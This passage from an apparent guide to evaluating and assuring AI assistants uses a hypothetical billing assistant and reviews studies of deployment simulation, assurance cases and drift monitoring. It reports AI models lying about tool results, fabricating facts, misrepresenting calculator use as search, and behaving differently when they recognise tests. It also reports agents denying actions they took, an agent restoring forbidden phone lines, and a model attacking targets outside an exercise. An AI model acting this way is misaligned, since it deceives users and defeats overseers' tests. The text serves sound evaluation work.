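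A replay can also fail if the customer's information has changed since the original conversation. Suppose a customer complained in August about a missing refund, and the company replays the conversation in October with the customer's current account. The refund has arrived by then, so the replay no longer tests how the system handles a missing refund. The company should save the account summary and policy documents as they stood during the original conversation. It should also disconnect the replay from the real handover queue, or its staff will receive hundreds of disputes that they settled months ago.

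A *shadow run* tests the new release on each live message as it arrives, instead of on old data. No one sees the new release's answers. A pilot goes further by letting a few customers use the new release.

| Method | What it reproduces | What it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases with imitation tools | The assistant's handling of known problems | Customers' own wording, and tool faults that nobody thought to include |
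| Log replay | Real messages up to a chosen point | The customer's reaction to a new answer |
| Simulated tools | Plausible results for actions that would be unsafe or impossible to repeat | Real results that the simulator guesses wrongly |
| Shadow run | Today's messages, accounts and tool faults | The customer's reaction, since the customer sees only the old release's answer |
| Limited pilot | Whole conversations with real consequences | Very rare failures, other seasons and customers outside the pilot |

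### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has checked how well log replay predicts the behaviour of its chat models after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
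2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its frequency in the sample as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were deception, such as inventing facts or misrepresenting a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. It registered a first set on 6 March, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected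 the results.

Here are five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

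OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The error was much larger for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation forecast a sharp fall in this behaviour, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

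Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts existed only for the disallowed-content categories. In the 13 cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so those prompts could not show a change.

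Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, a difference that would also appear in the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse the GPT-5.2 rates.

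The simulation also failed to beat this "no change" forecast on the study's main test. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer more often where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 (8 of 11) than where they had stayed about the same (3 of 9). This is encouraging, because large changes matter most to a release decision. But a developer doesn't know which behaviours changed until after the release, so it can't decide in advance to use the simulation for those and last month's figures for the rest.

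### Splitting the error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again, after its release, on openings from its own real conversations. Write $r_{\text{old}}$ for its simulated failure rate on the previous model's conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ for its simulated rate on its own, and $r$ for its actual rate. Then

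$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}.$$

The ratio $r_{\text{old}}/r_{\text{new}}$ isolates the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the test environment are the same in both runs. The ratio $r_{\text{new}}/r$ isolates the effect of the environment. These ratios can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when neither is close to 1.

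The test environment caused most of the largest forecast errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served users, which they have since fixed. A company with a similar problem can also repair its test environment, even though it can't control what customers ask.

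More recent logs may reduce the remaining error. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

The study also excluded business customers, users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, and every conversation with a file attached. In the hypothetical billing profile, the last exclusion would remove a third of all conversations and 86% of the foreign-currency disputes, the kind that assistant A handles worst.

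The simulation replaces only one reply, so its rates are per reply, while the billing claim is per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. It might matter more for billing, where a wrong answer in the second message can affect everything that follows.

Replay can reveal new kinds of failure too. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but this is only one example, and it was a fairly common failure found in hindsight. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures still need targeted tests or the forecasting methods described earlier.

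### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The tests ranged from public maths and coding benchmarks to private tests for deception. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI reports that 5.1% of replayed conversations were classified as tests, about the same rate as for real ones.

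These figures measure whether GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. The researchers also searched its written reasoning to see whether it thought about being tested while it worked. In two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and cheating, 62% and 76% of runs included reasoning about grading or oversight, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

If a system fails less often when it recognises a test, its reliability claim is threatened because extra testing can't correct for the difference. Suppose a hypothetical billing assistant fails seriously in 1% of the conversations it believes are tests and 4% of all others. If it recognises every test, 2,703 test conversations would produce about 27 failures and an upper confidence bound of 1.4%. The company would accept the assistant because this is below its 2.5% limit, and customers would then see a failure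 rate of about 4%. If the assistant recognised only 5% of the test conversations as tests, as with replayed logs, the measured failure rate would be about 3.9% and the company would reject it.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found explicit signs of such awareness in 41% to 51% of its runs with GPT-6 Astra, depending on how much it let the model reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

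Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, but it often considered that the setting might be fake. The Institute could not tell how much this influenced the model's actions.

Recognising a test probably won't help a billing assistant avoid misreading a date, but it might make the assistant more careful to say when it could not find a policy. The company can remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User 14" and charges of exactly $100. It can then mix test transcripts with real ones, ask the model to tell them apart, and investigate if it does much better than chance.

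### Simulating tools for a coding agent

Replay is harder for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another LLM simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent.

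At first, the simulated runs were easy to spot. When GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task, it picked the simulated ending as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With all four, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

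A simulator that fools a judge may still give an inaccurate failure rate, and the researchers had tuned this one against that particular judge. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original work. The record of the original run helps the simulator least when a new model takes a very different approach, so the simulator may be least accurate for the models that have changed most.

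Results published elsewhere are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the judge picked out the original run 52.5% of the time, again close to guessing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that a newer judge chose the simulated run only 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models did the original work, so some of the difference may come from GPT-6 Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation.

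The same simulation gave stronger evidence about how GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 53%. The drop was 57% on tasks where neither model showed signs of recognising a test. An unrealistic environment may distort both models' rates in a similar way, so a comparison can be useful even when neither rate is accurate enough to support a reliability claim with a fixed limit.

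Whenever a company changes models, it should check again whether the new model recognises tests. Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The reassuring figures for GPT-5.2 may therefore not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The company can test the billing assistant without such an elaborate simulator by rerunning the assistant on the saved account summaries and policies. The tests should also reproduce the delays and errors that its tools have in real use.

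### Public conversations instead of private logs

An outside auditor, or a company without logs, could replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. The replayed conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

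That could help an auditor identify a model's most common problems, but it is too imprecise for the billing claim. If a forecast of 1.8% might be wrong by a factor of 2.44 in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.4%. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because the chats came from OpenAI's products. Public chats also don't include the account records that the billing assistant needs. Past conversations between customers and the company's support staff would be a better substitute, although customers may write differently to a person than to an AI system.

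### Predict, release to a few customers, compare and correct

Developers already use limited releases to find problems that their tests missed. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 on real work before its release, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's internal use at first. OpenAI also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in use. Selected partners and employees can reveal problems, but they may not represent ordinary customers well enough to estimate a failure rate.

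The billing company can design a pilot that also checks its forecast. The numbers here are hypothetical. Release 1.3 is serving customers, and release 1.4 is the candidate.

The company starts by replaying recent conversations through release 1.3. If reviewers find serious failures in 2.4% of that release's live conversations but only 1.2% of the replayed ones, the test environment doesn't reproduce some failures, and the company should fix the environment before continuing.

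The company then draws 2,703 recent conversations and runs release 1.4 on their openings, with the saved account summaries and policies. Since the claim covers whole conversations, a person or an LLM has to play the customer after the first new reply, using the facts in the log. Release 1.4 fails seriously in 49 conversations (1.8%), and the test plan allows up to 54. Before the pilot begins, the company writes down this rate as its forecast, along with the grading rules and the result that would count as a mismatch.

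For the next month, a random 10% of customers get release 1.4 and everyone else stays on release 1.3. The pilot group produces about 1,000 conversations. Reviewers grade conversations from both groups without knowing which release produced them. Staff also read the pilot conversations the same day so they can contact anyone who received bad advice. A single confirmed disclosure of private details ends the pilot.

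The company has decided that 28 or more serious failures will count as a mismatch. If the true rate is 1.8%, that many would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The pilot is meant to catch a large difference between testing and use. It would detect a doubling of the rate more than 90% of the time, but a rise to 2.5% only about 30% of the time. It is also too small to support the claim by itself, because even 18 failures in 1,000 conversations would give an upper bound of 2.7%.

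Suppose reviewers find 31 serious failures, or 3.1%. The company first checks whether the failure rate for release 1.3 has also jumped. If it has, something may have changed for all customers, such as the refund policy. If it hasn't, the company replays the pilot conversations through release 1.4 in the test environment. A result of 3.0% would mean that the environment is realistic and that the pilot customers brought harder disputes than those in the logs. The company would then need to update its operational profile.

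Suppose instead that the replay gives 1.9%. Then

$$\frac{1.8}{3.1} = \frac{1.8}{1.9}\times\frac{1.9}{3.1} \approx 0.95 \times 0.61,$$

so most of the error comes from the environment. The transcripts show the policy search timing out. The company adds timeouts to its test environment, as often as they occur in use, and changes the assistant to hand over when the search fails. The changed assistant is a new release, so it needs fresh test conversations, a new written forecast and another pilot.

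Multiplying every future forecast from the old environment by 1.7 would be quicker, but the forecasts could still be wrong. The factor is imprecise because it was estimated from only 31 failures, and it may not apply to other kinds of failure. In OpenAI's study, the same simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly but underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

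## Arguing from test results to the claim

In a hypothetical example, release 1.4 of the billing assistant passed its acceptance test, then failed seriously in 3.1% of pilot conversations, mostly because the test environment left out the policy search's timeouts. The arithmetic was right, but passing the test could show that the assistant met the claim only if the test environment behaved like the real one.

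In an *assurance case*, a company writes out the premises that connect its test result to its claim, so that someone else can check them. The driving standard UL 4600 calls for this kind of evidence-backed argument, which is usually called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) contrasts this with following a safety standard. An auditor can check every document that the standard requires, but the reason those documents show that the system is safe stays implicit. This becomes a problem when a new kind of system breaks an assumption behind the standard, such as the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple.

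### The parts of a case

| Part | What it is | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The serious-failure rate is below 2.5% |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Consumer accounts, English, charges from the past year |
| Argument | The reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger one | Few failures on representative conversations imply a low failure rate in use |
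| Evidence | A record or result that someone can inspect | The test report |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | The mix of disputes will stay within a stated range |
| Defeater | A specific reason for doubting a claim or a step | The policy search never fails in testing |

An assumption that may not hold can become a restriction on use. In an example from Adler and Klaes, a system detects workers with an infrared camera. This works only if their body heat is visible, so the site may have to restrict what workers wear.

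Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In GSN, a claim is a "goal", an argument step is a "strategy" and an item of evidence is a "solution", and there are separate symbols for context and assumptions. CAE uses the three words in its name. A small case can also be written in ordinary sentences.

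### A case for the billing assistant

After the pilot, the company fixes the timeout problem and calls the result release 1.5. The company's main claim is that release 1.5 will fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations within the ODD until the claim expires. It supports this claim with five subclaims. All the details are hypothetical.

| Subclaim | Evidence | A defeater | What would answer it |
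|---|---|---|---|
| The operational profile represents use | Counts of each kind of dispute in three months of logs | The logs come from telephone calls, and chat customers may bring other disputes | Counts from the pilot, and a new calculation with the worst plausible mix |
| The oracle is accurate enough | An expert audit of the LLM judge | The judge and the experts read only transcripts | Regrading a sample with a log of every tool call |
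| The failure rate is below the limit | 45 serious failures in 2,703 new conversations, for an upper bound of 2.1% | Many of the conversations came from one payment outage | Sampling records, and a bound that allows for related cases |
| The assistant detects and handles use outside the ODD | Tests in which an ordinary dispute turns into a fraud report | Nobody picks up handovers at night | Trial handovers at all hours |
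| Changes trigger a review | An agreed list of changes and a release log | The supplier updates the model without telling anyone | A fixed model version, or a contract that requires notice |

The defeater about transcripts is serious. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested AI agents on banking conduct rules and found 287 runs in which the agent broke a rule. In 26% of them, two LLM judges agreed that the agent had denied taking the action it took. Typically, it processed a customer's withdrawal from a credit agreement after the deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Someone reading only the messages would see a correct refusal. Similarly, a billing transcript could show a confident answer but not the failed policy search behind it.

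An oracle that checks only the outcome can miss failures too. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs from a public benchmark in which an agent handled customer service for a telephone company. The agent was not supposed to restore a phone line once it had seen that the contract had ended. It restored the line anyway in 30 of the 32 runs where this rule applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

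If $V$ is a real failure and $F$ is a failure that the oracle reports, then

$$\Pr(V) \le \Pr(F) + \Pr(V \text{ and not } F).$$

The acceptance test bounds only the first term on the right. Suppose the billing company also has experts audit 600 random conversations that the oracle passed, and they find no missed failures. The upper bound on missed failures is then about 0.5%, which brings the total to 2.6%, just above the limit. The two 95% bounds together give only 90% confidence in that total, because either could be wrong. The company would need a larger audit before accepting the claim.

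The subclaim about use outside the ODD matters even if the assistant answers those customers well. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats any operation outside the ODD as cancelling the guarantees that depend on the ODD, however capable the system is. The 2,703 test conversations provide no evidence about fraud reports, so the case needs separate evidence that the assistant hands them over.

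The subclaim about changes may be the hardest for a buyer to support. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the owner of an AI product often depends on another company's model, which may change without notice.

The company should keep a record of each defeater, including the ones it has answered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for these records, based on 46 earlier papers. For the transcript problem, the card might record that an outside reviewer raised it about release 1.5, that it affects the oracle, and that experts regraded 200 conversations using the tool logs. It would also list the remaining risks, such as actions the logs do not capture, and the events that should reopen the question, such as adding a new tool. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example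 systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help users.

### Closing the gaps with Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way to build these arguments. They want each step to be *deductive* wherever possible, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the larger claim must be true. In an *inductive* step, true subclaims only make the larger claim more likely.

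The billing case does not yet meet this standard. All five subclaims could be true of release 1.4, with its unrealistic test environment, even if the main claim is false. The company therefore needs a sixth subclaim, that it tested the release that customers will get, in an environment that fails as often as the real one. It also needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a *side claim*, which here would be that the six subclaims cover everything that could make the main claim false. A review of past incidents could support the side claim. If the company can't support it yet, it can mark the gap in the case as "something missing here", as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, so that nobody forgets it.

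Their method also exposes loose wording. In their example, a report states that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures along the way are ignored, so they change the wording to N successes in a row with no other failures. The billing company should similarly state that it planned 2,703 conversations and discarded no earlier runs.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide defeaters into two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence does not support the claim, such as an unrealistic test environment. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a 3.1% failure rate in the pilot. The company has to show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case, or knowingly accept the remaining doubt. A separate team can also write a *countercase*, an argument that the main claim is false, which succeeds if it contains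 even one strong defeater.

To judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, the company can ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence $e$ for a claim $c$ is

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)},$$

which is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the billing company wants to distinguish an assistant with a 1.8% failure rate from one at the 2.5% limit. The better assistant has a 12% chance of passing the 119-conversation plan and the worse one 5%, so a pass has a weight of about 0.4. For the 2,703-conversation plan, the chances are 80% and 5%, and a pass has a weight of about 0.9.

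Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer to make this comparison without numbers. In their example, a company checked its oracle on the previous version of a system, which had slightly different requirements. An oracle that misjudges the new requirements could have done just as well in that check, so the check is no evidence that the oracle judges them correctly. The billing company would have the same problem if it audited its LLM judge before rewriting its refund policy.

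### How much confidence the whole case deserves

The 95% in the billing claim accounts only for chance in which conversations were chosen and how the assistant answered them, not for doubts about the profile, the oracle or the test environment. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put the statistical calculation in one branch of the argument and those doubts in another. They also assess confidence separately from whether the reasoning is sound.

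Small doubts about each subclaim can add up to a large doubt about the whole claim. If the company is 95% sure of each of its six subclaims and they are independent, it can be only $0.95^6$, or about 74%, sure that all six are true. If they are not independent, the total doubt could be as high as 30%, the sum of the six separate doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) likewise found, for part of a case about whether an AI system could help with cyberattacks, that 95% confidence in a seven-part argument required 99.3% confidence in each part.

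The numbers may also be unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a case and got implausible results from all 12 by altering the inventors' own examples. The billing company would do better to use such numbers to find the weakest subclaim than as a pass mark for the whole case.

### When two pieces of evidence share a weakness

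A second line of evidence can make up for doubts about the first, provided that the same mistake would not undermine both. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show how much this matters. Let $a$ be the chance that the claim is false even though the assumption behind the evidence is true, and let $p$ be the chance that the assumption is false. If a false assumption makes the evidence worthless, the doubt from one line of evidence is at most $p + a(1-p)$. With two similar lines, it is at most

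$$r + a(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the chance that both assumptions are false. With $a$ and $p$ both at 10%, one line gives 81% confidence. A second raises this to 89.1% if $r$ is 1%, but to only 85.5% if $r$ is 5%. If the two assumptions are always true or false together, $r$ is 10% and the second line adds nothing.

If the same LLM judge grades both the billing company's acceptance test and its pilot, the two results are not fully independent evidence. A judge that overlooks wrong refund deadlines will make both too favourable. Having experts grade the pilot would remove that shared weakness, though the experts and the judge might still rely on the same flawed definition of "materially wrong".

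In Huang's study, one monitor was trained on the benchmark's verdicts to predict failures. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, compared with 93 expected if the two were unrelated. The monitor caught none of the 30 forbidden line restorations, while a version trained to recognise those violations caught 22. Huang's rule is to count two sources that share labels as one source of evidence, so the first monitor's agreement with the benchmark is not independent confirmation.

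In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied a case that combines testing with a mathematical check that a program matches its specification. With one set of beliefs, either line of evidence alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. With another set, adding a successful check to a successful test lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. They had pessimistically assumed that a program was more likely to pass the check if the specification was wrong, so passing raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, but the example shows why a company should not assume that more good results always mean more confidence.

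### Using evidence from another deployment

Huang defines a deployment as the combination of a model, its settings, a prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and an environment, which includes the users. A change to any of these makes a new deployment, and the old evidence then counts only if someone can argue that the change does not affect it. *The Harness Is the Model* supports this caution, because changing the software around the same LLM changed how well it followed the banking rules. The effect differed between models, so a company can't measure it on one model and assume it will be the same for another.

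Even a change that improves the system creates a new deployment. Huang considered a gate that blocks any request to restore a phone line after the agent has seen that the contract has ended. When Huang replayed the recorded requests, the gate blocked all 30 forbidden ones. If every request has to pass through the gate, the new deployment can't carry out a forbidden one. But the other test results came from an agent without a gate, and nobody knows what the agent would do after a refusal. It might tell the customer that the line is working again. The gate's guarantee therefore can't simply be combined with the old failure rate.

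Suppose company 2 wants to use company 1's test results for the hypothetical assistant A. Reweighting the results to match company 2's mix of disputes gives a sound figure only if the two companies use the same release and tools, their customers present each kind of dispute in similar ways, and their policies are equally easy to apply. If only the refund rules differ, company 2 could run new tests on missing refunds and reuse the results for duplicate charges. Before reusing them, it should test the assistant on a small sample of its own duplicate-charge disputes to check that it does about as well as in company 1's tests.

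### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The case can also become paperwork that nobody uses to make decisions. Both happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as a documentation exercise.

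Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that a required search for defeaters, together with countercases and outside reviewers, can counter this bias. But review does not always cure overconfidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their results even though they reviewed and repeated one another's work.

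Outside reviewers have found gaps in a published AI safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months reviewing a case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. They found that the main claim depended on an undefined term. They also could not tell whether "the system" included the tools and memory around the model, or who would use it and for what. Several of the tests overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of separate tests would have.

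These are basic problems, and most concern the wording of the claim rather than the quality of the tests. But Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so this was not a neutral trial of the method. Finding gaps in an argument also doesn't show that systems with reviewed arguments fail less often. The reviewers warn that a case helps only if the organisation uses it to understand risks. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented defeaters make it easier to game an audit.

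A company can check whether its own case has had any practical effect by counting the defeaters that led it to change the system, the tests or the claim, as the timeouts did in the billing example.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that, with closer contact, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing information before going further. The billing company should therefore show reviewers the claim and its six subclaims before it pays for 2,703 test conversations. Each reviewer should list the weak points alone before seeing the company's list or discussing the case with the others, so that they don't all overlook the same problem.

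## Detecting when the claim no longer holds

Release 1.5 of the hypothetical billing assistant has passed its test, but four kinds of event could make the claim about it false before the claim's end date. A change in the mix of disputes alters $P(x)$, the probability of each demand $x$. A new policy or a new model alters $p(x)$, the probability that the assistant fails on $x$. The fourth kind is a request from outside the ODD, which the calculation did not cover.

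| Event | Billing example | Signal without graded answers | What only graded answers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request outside the ODD | A duplicate-charge dispute turns into a fraud report | A boundary check | Whether the assistant failed on requests that the check missed |
| Changed mix of demands | Foreign-currency disputes rise after the holidays | Counts of each kind of dispute | Whether each kind still fails as often as in the test |
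| Changed relation between input and correct answer | The refund deadline moves from 30 days to 14 | None in the conversations | Whether the old answers are now wrong |
| Changed system | The supplier updates the model | A release note, or a test for changed outputs | Whether the new version fails more often |

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions a system was tested in and those it is used in. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer to each input stays the same. In a *concept shift*, the correct answers change.

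Counting conversations by type can quickly reveal a change in the mix. The hypothetical assistant A reaches the 2.5% limit at company 1 when foreign-currency disputes grow from 5% to 8.4% of conversations. At 10,000 conversations a month, that is a rise from about 17 disputes a day to 28, which daily counts would show within a few days.

A concept shift is much harder to notice. If the policy team forgets to update the documents that the assistant searches, customers will ask the same questions as before and the assistant will answer just as confidently. Someone has to grade the answers against the new deadline, and an LLM judge that still has the old policy would pass them all.

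### Requests from outside the ODD

If a share $q$ of demands comes from outside the ODD, and the failure rates inside and outside are $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$, the overall failure rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_{\text{in}} + q\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose that 5% of conversations fall outside the tested environment, and that the assistant fails seriously in 1% of conversations inside it and 20% of those outside. The overall rate of serious failure is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%, about double the tested rate. In the worst case, where every outside conversation fails, it would be 5.95%.

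A run-time boundary check can lower the total by sending some outside requests to staff. If the check catches a share $d$ of all outside requests and staff make no serious mistakes, the second term falls to $q(1-d)\,r_{\text{out}}$. But a check that catches more outside requests usually also flags more ordinary ones.

In a hypothetical month, 500 of 10,000 conversations fall outside the ODD. A lenient setting catches 60% of them and flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations, while a strict setting catches 95% and flags 8%. With the failure rates above, the strict setting reduces serious failures from about 135 to about 92, but it raises needless handovers of ordinary customers from 48 to 760. If a serious failure costs $80, the strict setting is worthwhile only if a needless handover costs less than about $4.70. Needless handovers also count as grade 2 failures, so the strict setting would use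 up most of the claim's 10% limit on those failures.

The company can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, but measuring the miss rate requires a representative sample of everything outside the ODD, and no such sample exists. Kläs and colleagues therefore count only simple checks with a measurable effect, such as using GPS to tell whether a car is in Germany. In their example, half of all use outside the intended conditions happens outside Germany. GPS detects 99% of those cases, so the check removes 49.5% of use outside the intended conditions from the calculation. They also recommend more elaborate detectors, but only as a final safeguard that is not counted in the calculation.

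The check's decisions also need grading. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the car needed to brake. Similarly, a customer who leaves happy after a handover might have got the same answer from the assistant. If the company saves each conversation up to the handover, along with the release number and the kind of dispute, it can replay the conversation and grade what the assistant would have written.

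### When changed inputs do no harm

An alarm that went off whenever the inputs looked unusual would often be false. For example, if duplicate charges rose from 70% to 80% of disputes at company 1, and the other kinds shrank in proportion, assistant A would fail less often.

The same thing happens with real data. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, tested an income-prediction model trained on Californian survey data. The average inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota.

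### Checking accuracy without labels

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test for lost accuracy directly. Their filter checks whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data is at most a margin $m$ below its accuracy on the original test data. It works in four steps:

1. For each prediction, record signs of the model's confidence, such as the probability of its top answer and the gap between its top two answers.
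2. On a separate labelled dataset, fit a formula that converts these signs into a probability that the prediction is correct.
3. Average these probabilities over the original test data and over the new data, to get estimated accuracies $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$.
4. Run a *non-inferiority test*, which assumes that $\mu_{\text{new}} < \mu_{\text{test}} - m$ and looks for evidence against this.

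With strong enough evidence, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", so a shortage of data cannot pass for good performance.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with $m$ set to zero. Accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points in about 8,400 of them, and the filter returned "suitable" in none of those. The filter made some mistakes when accuracy had fallen by less. The trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, because they reuse three trained models and 46 groups of images in many combinations.

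The guarantee against false passes depends on the estimated accuracy being right on the new data, or on knowing how wrong it is. If $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, the corrected margin is

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}.$$

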